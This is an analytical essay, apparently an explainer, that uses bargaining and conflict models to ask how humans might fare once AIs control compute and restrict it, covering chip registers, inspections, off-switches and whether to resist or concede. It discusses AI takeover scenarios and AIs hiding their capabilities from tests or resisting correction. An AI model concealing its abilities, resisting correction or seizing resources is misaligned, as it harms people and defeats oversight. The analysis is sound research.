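Suppose the AI cares only about its own output. It will leave people the share of resources they need, *h*, only if *h* is less than (1 − θ) + γ. The first term is the share of output people can withhold, and the second is the share they can destroy. If the AI needs people for 30 percent of its output and they could destroy another 5 percent, their leverage is 35 percent and they can keep a tenth of the resources. If the AI needs them for only 2 percent and they could still destroy 5 percent, their leverage is 7 percent, and the AI would accept no deal that gives them a tenth.

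Once the AI is fully independent, the first term disappears and people can keep their share only if *h* is less than γ. As in Goldstein's model, the damage from a conflict limits what the AI will concede. If leaving people a tenth would reduce the AI's output from 100 to 90, it prefers the deal to a conflict that would destroy 20, but not to one that would destroy only 5.

The problem is that γ is a fraction of a growing total. The example below assumes that people need a tenth of the resources and can destroy 20 units of output, however much the AI produces.

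| What the AI could produce with everything | Damage people can do | Relative cost of conflict | Can people keep a tenth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 percent | Yes |
| 200 | 20 | 10 percent | No, the two are only equal |
| 400 | 20 | 5 percent | No |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1 percent | No |

In this example, people concede nothing and are just as dangerous in the last row as in the first. They lose leverage because the AI has grown, whereas in Fearon's model people become weaker only by giving something up.

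A compute denial could add to this loss. Suppose people need large data centers to do half of the 20 units of damage, for example to find weaknesses in the AI's software. After a denial, they could destroy only 10 units, so they would lose the ability to keep a tenth of the resources even before the AI could produce more than 100 units.

Even when an acceptable deal exists, people may not get it. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 percent of them, some division would have left both an uncaring AI and people better off than they would be without each other. The two sides reached such a division in only 37 percent, because in the other cases where one existed, the AI had enough bargaining power to keep most of the gains. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the assumptions, so they are not estimates of what will happen.

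AIs' dependence on people also helps only those who can't easily be undercut. If an AI needs electricians and any of ten similar towns can provide them, the towns will compete until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A single organization representing all ten could ask for much more. Controlling a scarce input such as compute can also give people this bargaining power, but if AIs denied them compute, that control would pass to the AIs.

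Mohseni draws a comparison with horses and mules in the United States, whose population fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. The decline didn't require anyone to dislike horses. The comparison is harsher than the model because horses could not threaten anyone with a conflict.

### How much rests on the assumptions

Mohseni assumes rather than derives that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on people, gain bargaining power, and be able to hurt people more in a conflict. The argument also requires people's ability to do harm to grow more slowly than AI output. If new jobs for humans keep appearing, the AI might never become fully independent.

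The assumption about harm is especially open to doubt. If a larger AI economy ran on one power grid, the same act of sabotage could destroy more output each year, and γ might not fall. γ could instead fall faster than in the table if the AI spread its data centers over several continents and kept spares. People's threats would also have to be believable. An AI might reasonably doubt that people would start a conflict that would be far worse for them than giving in, however much damage they could do.

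Growth could help people by making them easier to satisfy. If AI output rose from 100 to 2,000 while resources became more than ten times as productive again in human hands, *h* would fall below 1 percent, and a deal would be possible even in the last row of the table. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point. And if people can't do any damage, an independent AI that doesn't care about them has no reason to leave them any share.

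The calculations so far have left out AIs that care about people. Mohseni measures care on a scale from 0, for an AI that values only its own output, to 1, for an AI that values only human welfare. Suppose the AI is independent, people can't harm it, and they need a tenth of the resources. If the AI can produce 10 units with all the resources, its care has to be above 0.61 for it to leave people that tenth. If it can produce 1,000, its care has to be above 0.99, because leaving them the same tenth means giving up much more output. The exact figures depend on the units for output and welfare, but in any fixed units, the required care rises with how much the AI can produce.

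This rise happens only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that each extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it as its capability grows. If its goals are satiable, the required level of care stays below a fixed limit. Mohseni tested this in cases where the AI was very independent and powerful. The typical level of care required was 0.98 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 when it did not.

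An AI with modest goals would change the result further. In Mohseni's formula, output rises with every unit of resources, so the AI loses output by leaving any to people. But an AI that had no use for more than 60 percent of the world's resources would lose nothing by leaving people the other 40 percent. People could then keep their share without any leverage, and Mohseni agrees that they would lose nothing if the AI left them alone.

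Satiable goals are a good reason to doubt that AIs would take people's food or land, but a weaker reason to expect AIs to leave people their compute. In the scenario, the AIs restrict compute to prevent rivals, not because they are short of chips, and a rival could threaten even a modest goal.

Another of Mohseni's results supports this distinction. Suppose people value being able to correct the AI as well as consumption, and no amount of consumption would make up for losing that ability entirely. A powerful AI with a limited goal then still needs some care for people before it will accept correction, because correction might stop it from reaching the goal. The more likely correction is to work, the more the AI has to care about people to allow it. If people put a fifth of their weight on control, and full control would give them a 10 percent chance of correcting the AI, the required care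 is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.33. If the chance is 80 percent, it is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.8. A large data center might pose no threat to an AI's supply of resources but still be the one thing that could let people replace the AI.

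## How does monitoring make the next restriction cheaper?

In the example based on Fearon's model, each slice of compute is worth 0.1 to the restricting AIs, so they would not take one if enforcing the new limit used resources worth 0.15. If a register of who owns which chips reduced that figure to 0.02, they would gain 0.08 from each slice. If building the register took resources worth 0.3, the gain from a single slice would not justify it, but the total gain would exceed 0.3 by the fifth slice, even with later gains discounted. If the AIs already had a register for some other reason, even the first slice would be worth taking.

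This could happen without people becoming any weaker. The AIs would just find it easier to do something they already wanted to do.

### Registering guns, then confiscating them

Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope and uses gun registration as an example. To confiscate guns without knowing who owns them, a government must search every home, rely on informers, or accept that many owners will ignore the law. Searching every home would also anger people without guns, including some who might otherwise support a ban. Once owners have registered, the police need to visit only those who don't hand in their guns.

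Registration may also remove a legal obstacle. The US Constitution forbids police from searching every house in a city, but a judge could issue a warrant for one person's home based on a record that the person owns a banned gun.

Volokh lists several other ways registration might lead to confiscation, such as by changing how people think about gun ownership, but finds only the idea that it makes confiscation practically and legally easier fairly plausible. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh accepts that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it, and that registration might instead provoke gun owners into fighting harder against further controls.

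The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, a blog version of the argument, adds an imaginary vote on street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras. Another 20 percent want them only if the police soon erase the recordings and don't use facial recognition. The other 60 percent want facial recognition and permanent records. But 30 percent of the people who like either kind of camera would vote against the system because they think it is too expensive.

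In the example, the full system would fail with 42 percent if it were put to a vote at the start. Plain cameras would pass with 56 percent. Once the city has paid for them, adding facial recognition costs nothing extra, and it passes with 60 percent.

This works only because most voters wanted facial recognition from the beginning and the price was holding some of them back. If only 40 percent had wanted it, installing the cameras would not have changed the result. A chip register would likewise lead to further restrictions only if the AIs wanted them and had held off because imposing them was too much trouble. AIs that feared a human-built rival would probably want at least some further restrictions.

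Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers a new measure would give the government, and what else those would make easier. In 1942, a lawyers' group raised this kind of worry about withholding income tax from wages, one of Higgs's examples. It warned Congress that withholding would make the tax so easy to collect that it could become a way to put new burdens on low-paid workers.

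However, a register of chip clusters exposes the owners who obey far more than the ones the AIs have most reason to fear. Suppose 1,000 of a region's million buildings contain a cluster, and 900 owners declare theirs. The AIs could seize those 900 clusters in 900 visits, but without other clues they would still have to search more than 999,000 buildings to find the other 100.

### Chips, data centers and researchers

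The most detailed plans for enforcing limits on AI come from people who want human governments to impose them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, wrote the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to stop anyone from building AI that could take control from people. In the scenario, AI has already taken control, but AIs trying to stop people from building rivals would face many of the same practical problems.

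*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), also written for human governments, proposes a similar sequence. Governments would first set up standard ways to measure and report the compute that AI systems use, then impose hard caps on it, partly through security features in the chips.

The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Each country would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center, and production would stop wherever such tracking wasn't possible.

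A chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for, so the treaty also covers the data centers. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the computations to check that the operator had described them honestly. If they still couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to submit all the code and data and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

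The drafters say that concentrated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary." They see this as an advantage, because a country that expects to lose its chips if it breaks the agreement has less reason to break it. Concentration would also make a later confiscation easier.

Controlling hardware then creates a need to control research. According to the draft treaty, the compute needed to train an AI of a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a task that takes 16 chips today would take one within three years, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. The drafters doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway, so they propose to restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

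A chip register is not much help in enforcing limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips to develop. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the researchers themselves. The draft treaty puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 people, while about 70,000 attend the leading conferences. Governments could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

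*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also considers more intrusive methods, including monitoring software on work computers, secure offices where staff can't bring their own devices, lie detectors, sting operations, and official review of research before publication. If AI systems came to do most AI research, however, inspectors could focus on chips again, because a secret project would no longer need rare human experts.

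Each level of monitoring makes a different further step easier. A government with a register of chips knows where to go to seize them. If it also has an off-switch in every data center, it can shut the chips down without seizing them. A list of researchers shows whom to keep away from computers, or whom to arrest. None of these plans recommends using the information this way except to enforce the ban, but the government would still have it.

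The drafters know this. They concede that a government could abuse centralized chips and lists of researchers, but think the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Their safeguards include:

- The United States and China would both have to approve any surprise inspection, and no country would have to accept more than 20 a year.
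- Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site, and sensitive sites could have less intrusive monitoring.
- A country could use force only as a last resort and only to stop dangerous AI work. It would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop when the threat ended.
- Whistleblowers would have legal protection and a right to asylum.

The drafters also intend the restrictions to end once people can build advanced AI safely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that officials could use some of its methods for political repression, and recommends automated checks that involve a human only when they find a problem. It describes whistleblower programs as much less open to abuse.

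These are serious safeguards, but most of them work because the United States and China distrust each other and both have a veto. Rival AIs might set up similar safeguards among themselves. For example, an AI that distrusted the others might insist that no AI could use the chip register alone. But people would have no veto, and the AIs might have no plan to lift the restrictions.

### When inspection is too dangerous to accept

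Inspections can also make an attack easier, as they probably did when American planners chose bombing targets in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is a major reason countries seldom agree to limit their weapons. A country that fears cheating could ask for enough access to detect it, but inspectors who can confirm that a military base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to destroy the base.

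In Coe and Vaynman's model, one side could arm secretly and the other monitors it. A deal works only if inspectors detect cheating often enough to deter it but don't learn so much that their own side would rather attack than keep the deal.

An invented example shows how the tests work. Suppose people could build a rival AI and the restricting AIs are monitoring them. As in the Fearon example, all the compute is worth 1 a round, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so having it forever is worth 10. Without a deal, the AIs would attack immediately. The attack would be worth 8 to them and leave people with 1, and the fighting would destroy the rest. A secret project uses up 0.1 a round and has a 10 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, people can expect 9 from a conflict instead of 1.

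A round of secret work is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.1 = 0.62 to people, but it risks their reward for obeying. The AIs can offer people at most 1 more than they would get from a conflict, because peace is worth 10 and conflict 9. People lose this reward if the project succeeds, which ends the deal, or if inspectors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. If inspectors detect such an attempt with probability *t*, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). This is at least 0.62 when *t* is about 65 percent or more.

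The AIs also have to be better off keeping the deal. They could take all the compute for one round and then attack, using what the inspectors had learned. This plan is worth 1 + 0.9*W*, where *W* is the value of the attack. People could shut out the inspectors and start building, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.52. Peace has to give each side at least as much as its alternative, and the two sides have only 10 to share. The alternatives can therefore total at most 10, so *W* can be no more than about 8.3.

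| Type of monitoring | Chance of detecting a project each round | Value of an attack to the AIs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings from outside | 40 percent | 8.0 | No deal, because people would cheat |
| Visits to declared data centers | 75 percent | 8.2 | A deal is possible |
| Visits to any building at any time | 95 percent | 8.8 | No deal, because the AIs would attack |

A deal that needs inspections can survive only if people can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. If monitoring revealed nothing useful for an attack, people could safely allow as much of it as the AIs needed, so some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

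Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count during construction, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover its lack of supplies, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard." In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then decided that it couldn't accept such inspections itself.

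War on the Rocks applies the argument to AI but notes that some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. It warns that competitors may have less reason to hold back if winning an AI race could bring a lasting monopoly.

The trade-off would matter most while people could still fight back. If the AIs were already certain to win, inspections could hardly improve their chances. The AIs also wouldn't need people's permission if they could see everything through the power grid and the phone network.

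### Could inspectors learn one fact and nothing else?

American and Soviet negotiators eventually solved part of the problem. Their 1987 treaty banned intermediate-range land-based missiles, but a Soviet factory also made missiles that the treaty allowed. The United States developed a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The sensor and a less sweeping inspection plan persuaded both governments that the risk to their secrets was small.

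Coe and Vaynman also suggest an outside monitor who would see everything but report only whether a country was complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, which might be difficult if the only candidates were people and AIs.

Similar methods might work for AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes software that would read a company's code and report only whether it contained a forbidden training method. But inspectors would have to confirm that the software had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A simpler method in the draft treaty is to connect chips with slow cables. With 2025 training methods, chips connected this way can run an existing model but can't easily train a large new one. Chips that could reliably report on their own use might take two to five years to develop, according to an estimate the drafters cite.

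These methods would protect many secrets. A hospital could keep its patients' records private and still prove that it was not training a rival AI. People might accept more monitoring if it didn't reveal their defenses.

Limiting what chips report would do less to stop each restriction from making the next one easier, because a single fact can be enough for the next restriction. If a chip reports only its location, the AIs will still know where to find it if they later decide to seize it. The chip-tracking bills now before Congress would also reveal where chips are. Ideally, a chip would prove that it was obeying the rules without revealing its owner or address, but the drafters say that inspectors can't currently verify how chips are used without knowing where they are.

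An off-switch goes further than any kind of verification. The draft treaty lists remote deactivation as one possible method, and its drafters mention that China and the United States could install switches in each other's data centers. Each country could retaliate if the other misused its switch. If only the AIs had switches, people couldn't retaliate in this way when the AIs misused them.

### What governments do when they can see more

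Better information can change how a ruler treats everyone, including people who pose no threat. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu starts with a dictator who can't tell determined opponents from the rest of the population. To prevent an uprising, the dictator has to keep most people reasonably content, for example by paying for public services. Digital surveillance identifies the opponents, so the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

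Xu tested this in China, where counties introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. Xu compared changes in counties with a system to changes over the same years in counties without one. After introducing surveillance, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. This supports the theory, though the comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways. If officials introduced surveillance first where they expected trouble, some of the extra arrests might have happened anyway.

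In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues compared records of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the technology worked, much as Ritter and Conrad had used rain. Weather that usually makes protests more likely had less effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition. They also found that companies produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning one of these contracts than before. Unrest therefore led to purchases that helped prevent more unrest and may also have improved the technology available for the next purchase.

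This is the best evidence here that one step toward control can make the next one easier. But more software doesn't necessarily make repression cheaper, and neither study measured how much officials spent on each additional arrest. Both studies also concern human officials in a single authoritarian country. AIs, or governments that have to win elections, might use the same information differently.

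### The case for close monitoring

Close monitoring could also leave people freer. If the AIs couldn't tell a hospital's data center from a rebel's, they might ban both. The treaty's drafters similarly argue that without monitoring, the surest way to prevent dangerous training would be to get rid of all AI chips. Under their plan, which includes monitoring, people could keep using existing AI models, train small ones without asking anyone, and get exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

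Even selfish AIs might prefer the milder policy. In the earlier example, they discovered 630 secret data centers, 90 of which belonged to hostile groups, and each raid used 5 units of resources. Raiding every site would use 3,150 units. Suppose an inspection used only 1 unit and reliably showed whether a site's owners were hostile. Inspecting all 630 sites and raiding only the 90 hostile ones would then use 630 + 450 = 1,080 units. The AIs would save about two-thirds of the resources, and 540 harmless groups would keep their chips.

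With precise information, the AIs could also avoid punishing the neighbors of anyone who built a secret data center. But Xu's findings suggest that a ruler who can identify opponents has less reason to please everyone, as well as less reason to punish everyone. AIs that kept people comfortable partly to discourage rebellion might become less generous once they knew who was likely to rebel.

The argument also depends on whether inspections or shutdowns become easier. Making inspections easier protects harmless people in this example, but doing the same for shutdowns puts them in danger. If the AIs could shut down any site remotely using half a unit, shutting down all 630 would take 315 units. Inspecting them all and shutting down only the hostile ones would take 675, so the AIs would stop checking who was harmless.

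Even with an off-switch, the AIs would still have some reason for restraint, because the 5 units also included lost trade and any value the AIs placed on the people they hurt. If the AIs lost more than about 1.2 units by shutting down a harmless data center, inspecting first would still be the better choice.

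## Should the weaker side resist early or concede?

People would have their best chance of winning a conflict over compute before they had given any of it up. If they waited to see how far the restricting AIs would go, they might find out too late to respond. But early resistance could provoke the crackdown they feared. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats a standoff between an AI and human authorities as a game with two stable outcomes, one in which both attack and one in which neither does. An AI that expects people to strike has more reason to move first.

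The choice matters most before the point at which the scenario starts, while people's chance of winning a war is real but shrinking.

### When no offer makes waiting worthwhile

The political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a side that expects to grow weaker will fight instead of making a deal if the shift in power is large and fast enough. Nothing its opponent can offer today would then make up for the promises the opponent may later break.

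Suppose there is one round now and ten later, and having all the compute is worth 1 in each round, so 11 is at stake. A conflict destroys 20 percent of the value, and the winner keeps the rest. If people have a 30 percent chance of winning now, fighting is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 11 = 2.64 to them.

If people wait, the AIs can give them at most all of this round's compute, which is worth 1. After that, people can count only on what they could get by fighting. If their chance of winning has fallen to 5 percent, a later conflict is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4, so waiting is worth at most 1.4. No offer is then good enough, and people fight now. If their chance falls only to 25 percent, a later conflict is worth 2, so waiting can be worth up to 3 and a deal is possible. A deal becomes possible when the later chance of winning is at least 20.5 percent.

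Fighting leaves both sides worse off than a simple deal would. The AIs expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 11 = 6.16 from fighting, but they would keep 8 if they could bind themselves to let people have 3 in total.

The figure of 1.4 assumes that the AIs will dictate the later terms and offer people no more than a fight would get them. But a later conflict would destroy 2 of the 10 remaining units, so the AIs would rather concede up to 2 more than fight. If people were tough enough bargainers to get all of that, waiting would look much better:

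| People's later chance of winning | Fighting now | Most that waiting is worth if the AIs dictate later terms | Most that waiting is worth if people get the best terms the AIs would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 2.64 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 percent | 2.64 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 percent | 2.64 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Tough bargaining helps less when war does less damage. If a conflict destroyed only 10 percent, fighting now would be worth 2.97, while waiting for a 5 percent chance would be worth 2.45 even on the best terms.

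Under Powell's general condition, war is certain when the rising side's gain in strength from one round to the next exceeds what peace would save. Over a very long future, in which a single round hardly counts, this happens when the weaker side's chance of winning falls by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) in one round, where *d* is the share that war destroys. The limit is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth, and about 11 points if it destroys a tenth.

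Goldstein expects AI to cause unusually sudden shifts in power, because new abilities can appear abruptly as developers add compute and because AIs may speed up their own development. Such shifts have often raised the risk of war between states. Goldstein's examples include Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 and Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955.

However, people might not notice the shift in time to act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that a state would attack a rival close to building superintelligence, partly because policymakers with no experience of it would probably dismiss it as science fiction. That would make war less likely, but it could also lead a weaker side to miss its best chance to resist.

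Language models can follow the argument for acting early. In every simulated crisis Payne ran about a changing balance of power, the models reasoned that they should act before it shifted further. The scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so this is weak evidence of what a model would conclude without that warning.

### Giving ground slowly

Hirshleifer and colleagues find that small concessions can always prevent war between equally patient and well-informed sides. This is compatible with Powell's result because a slow decline allows deals that a sudden one rules out.

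Suppose people's chance of winning still falls from 30 to 5 percent, but by 2.5 points a round over the eleven rounds. Fighting in the first round is worth 2.64, as before. Fighting in the second would be worth 0.275 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.2, so people will wait if they can keep 44 percent of the compute this round. The share they will settle for drops to 40 percent in the second round and keeps falling by four points a round, to 4 percent in the last, and people never have a good reason to fight if they can keep these shares.

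Over the eleven rounds, people get 2.64, the same as fighting at the start was worth to them. The AIs get 8.36 instead of the 6.16 they would get from war, so they take the whole gain from avoiding it, as in Fearon's round-by-round model.

Unequal patience can break this arrangement. *How to win by concession and avoid unproductive conflict* (2009), a summary of the research by Hirshleifer and colleagues, says a key factor is how impatient the expected winner is compared with the likely loser. An impatient winner puts little value on compute that will arrive ten rounds from now, and may prefer to seize all the compute today. An AI that expected another AI to replace it soon might be less willing to wait than one whose position was secure.

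The result also requires concessions to come in small enough pieces. Powell argues that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem. If people and AIs both wanted a data center that they couldn't share, they could draw lots for it, giving people the same 30 percent chance they would have in a war, without the destruction. But if the AIs lost the draw, they could take the data center anyway.

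Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, find that a steady stream of payments keeps the peace better than one large payment. A stronger side that has received a lump sum can ask for more, but one that attacks while payments are still coming loses the rest. Some medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbors with annual payments. By this reasoning, people would do better to offer the AIs something the AIs needed repeatedly, such as maintenance work, than to hand over a chip factory.

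Schwarz and Sonin's peaceful solution may disappear if the two sides dislike risk. Each payment can make the stronger side even stronger, and a weaker side that fears being wiped out may prefer to fight before that becomes inevitable. They suggest a similar fear kept Tsar Nicholas II from sharing power with Russia's parliament in January 1917. He lost his throne two months later, but they think Louis XIV of France may have refused early concessions and won.

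### Concessions that come in one piece

Carrying out a bargain would sometimes change which side is stronger. Goldstein's historical example is the Golan Heights, high ground between Israel and Syria that would give either country a decisive advantage. Goldstein applies the idea to two possible disputes between AIs and people. Even a limited right to improve themselves would make AIs somewhat stronger, and accepting an off-switch would weaken them as soon as people could use it. Compromise on either issue would be unusually difficult.

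Goldstein doesn't discuss limits on human compute, but the reasoning extends to them. Compute looks easier to bargain over than an off-switch, since people can give up chips a thousand at a time, but its military value may not fall evenly with each thousand. If people needed 50,000 chips to train an AI that could defend them, going from 51,000 to 49,000 would weaken them far more than going from 90,000 to 60,000. Powell makes the same point about territory, where losing a small area such as a mountain pass can sharply change the odds of winning a war.

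This suggests that people should be most reluctant to make concessions that weaken their ability to refuse later demands. A few thousand ordinary chips are hardly worth a war, but letting the AIs install an off-switch in every remaining data center would take away most of that ability. AIs that wanted to avoid a fight would have good reason to put off such a demand and use salami tactics instead, asking for a series of concessions too small to fight over. People might also not know how much they could safely concede until they had conceded too much.

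### Does giving in buy safety?

Conceding makes sense only if it gets people something. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that a threat works best alongside a believable promise not to punish those who comply. They also argue that power makes threats more believable but promises less so, and their survey experiment, which asked Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China, supported this. A history of restraint made China's promises more convincing, and people were more likely to favor giving in when they believed both the threat and the promise. The experiment measured opinions about an invented crisis, which may differ from what governments do in a real one.

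Libya shows why a weak government might doubt such promises. Before he dismantled his nuclear program in 2003, Muammar al-Gadhafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his overthrow. In 2011, the United States joined a military intervention against his government.

Finland's experience in 1939 is harder to interpret. The Soviet Union demanded territory and bases to protect Leningrad, and Finland refused. After more than three months of war, Finland gave up more land than the Soviets had first asked for, according to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. The war may have killed 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Finland might have kept more land by conceding, but it stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in autumn 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next summer. The Baltic states were also smaller and easier to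 invade, so resistance might not have saved them.

*Introduction for Coercion, Survival, and War* reports that much weaker states have resisted about half of the United States' attempts to coerce them since the Second World War, and that half of those disputes ended only in war. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a weak state may fight a losing war to build a reputation that discourages later demands. Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that the weak state resists because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does.

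On Sechser's account, people who resisted early might get better treatment afterward even if they lost. His bargaining model also predicts that a strong state will demand less if it thinks its target is determined. But Levine and Ohanian show in *When to Appease and When to Punish* that letting a small attack go unanswered can signal strength or weakness, depending on how each type of defender behaves. AIs that could estimate people's strength accurately might not learn much from either resistance or concession.

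Conceding a little can at least reveal what the stronger side wants. Powell interprets British and French concessions to Hitler partly in this way. Britain went to war after it became increasingly sure that nothing it could accept would satisfy him. By then Germany had taken over Austria and Czechoslovakia, so the information came late, and it made war more likely.

People could try to stay strong enough to deter the AIs instead of fighting or giving way. Powell warns that deterrence can take too many resources to sustain. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that keeping up with the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government." In Powell's model, if two patient sides together used 15 percent of their resources to guard against each other, and a war would destroy only 10 percent, at least one of them would do better by attacking.

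### Promises made while people can still call a halt

Mohseni looks at a milder form of early resistance, in which people stop AI development before the AI becomes independent of them. Stopping keeps the current deal between people and the AI in place, while letting development continue means people will have to make a new deal with a stronger AI.

Suppose people now get 3 and the AI gets 7. If development continues, the total will grow to 100, but the AI will be stronger by then and will leave people only 1. People do better by halting, even though both sides would be better off if development continued and people got 10 and the AI got 90. If the AI could make a binding commitment now to give people 10, they would have no reason to halt.

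Such a promise would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it. Its terms would also depend on which side was stronger when they agreed. Mohseni therefore recommends securing promises while people can still stop the transition. An AI that cared enough about people wouldn't need to promise anything, but moderate care could make matters worse. In one of Mohseni's worked examples, moderate care led people to halt the transition more often, apparently because they had a better current deal to protect.

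People would also have to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI that proved highly capable, such an AI has reason to hide its ability, even if it means well. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI and tests expose concealment 30 percent of the time. In Mohseni's model, the AI will then hide its ability if hiding it would set the AI back by less than 7, provided that highly capable AIs are not too common. People who relied only on such tests could fail to notice that they were about to lose their leverage.

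*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives another reason to make agreements early. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will gain power from advanced AI. A group that might end up weak has reason to accept protections for the weak, but it may stop supporting them once it learns that it will be strong.

### Who would decide for humanity?

So far, we have treated "people" as a single side that wants the most for itself. In practice, a government or company might decide for everyone else, and its interests could differ from theirs. Powell shows that such a difference can cause a war that would not happen if each side were united.

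Suppose a government can accept a deal that leaves people 30 percent of the compute, or fight with a 30 percent chance of winning all of it. Fighting would destroy a fifth of the compute. People as a whole get 0.30 from the deal and can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from fighting, so they should take the deal. But whoever governs controls 90 percent of what people have, and the opposition controls the other 10 percent. The government thinks it has a 20 percent chance of staying in office if it signs, and a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins. It therefore fights, because the deal is worth 0.3 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.078 to it and fighting is worth 0.24 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.197.

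The same problem could lead a government to concede too much. If the chances of staying in office were reversed, perhaps because the AIs protected governments that cooperated, the government would accept any deal that left people with about 8 percent of the compute or more, even though people as a whole should hold out for at least 24 percent.

The people with the most leverage over an AI might also be in the least danger from it. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite controls the compute that an AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about people at all, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Everyone else becomes worse off much earlier unless the AI cares about them. By the time the elite had a selfish reason to resist, most people might already have lost a great deal.

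Even a world government might not be able to stop a few violators from ruining the AIs' trust in everyone.

### The strongest argument for accepting the limits

People in the scenario live well and could lose everything in a failed revolt. Suppose winning a revolt is worth 10 to them, a comfortable life under the limits is worth 6, and a failed revolt is worth 0. With a 5 percent chance of winning, a revolt is worth 0.5, so people should accept the limits unless they are more than 92 percent sure that the AIs will eventually take away their comfortable life too.

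This is a very good argument against armed resistance once the AIs hold most of the power, but it is weaker earlier on. With an even chance of winning, a revolt would be worth 5, and a 17 percent risk of losing everything by accepting the limits would be enough to justify one. The same people could therefore reasonably fight at first and submit later, even if their goals and their trust in the AIs stayed the same.

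The argument also omits alternatives to acceptance other than revolt, such as a strike or a lawsuit. Either might risk far less, and people could keep their comfortable lives if it failed, unless the AIs misread it as a threat.

Nobody knows how likely the AIs would be to later take away what they first let people keep. People who expect the controls to keep tightening will see a reason to resist early, while those who expect the AIs to stop at limiting compute may accept the limits, even if both groups see the same odds of winning.

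## What could stop the restrictions from tightening?

The balance of strength alone could halt the tightening in two ways. Defense dominance could make it harder to take each additional amount of compute, or the AIs could be so much stronger that they can ignore human computing altogether. People and AIs might also stop the process deliberately by settling on a limit that both recognize, or the restricting AIs could bind themselves to go no further. A shared law might protect people, and some of the AIs might have their own reasons to object.

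### A line that both sides can see

When two strangers are each asked to write down a positive whole number and promised a prize if their numbers match, most people write 1. It is no better than 7, but each stranger expects the other to think of it, which makes it a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that limits on war work the same way. Armies stop at rivers, coasts and borders, and avoid using gas or nuclear weapons, partly because each side expects the other to recognize the same limit.

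Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4, and if both go all out, each gets 0.1. If only one goes all out, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too, and a focal point can give each side that confidence.

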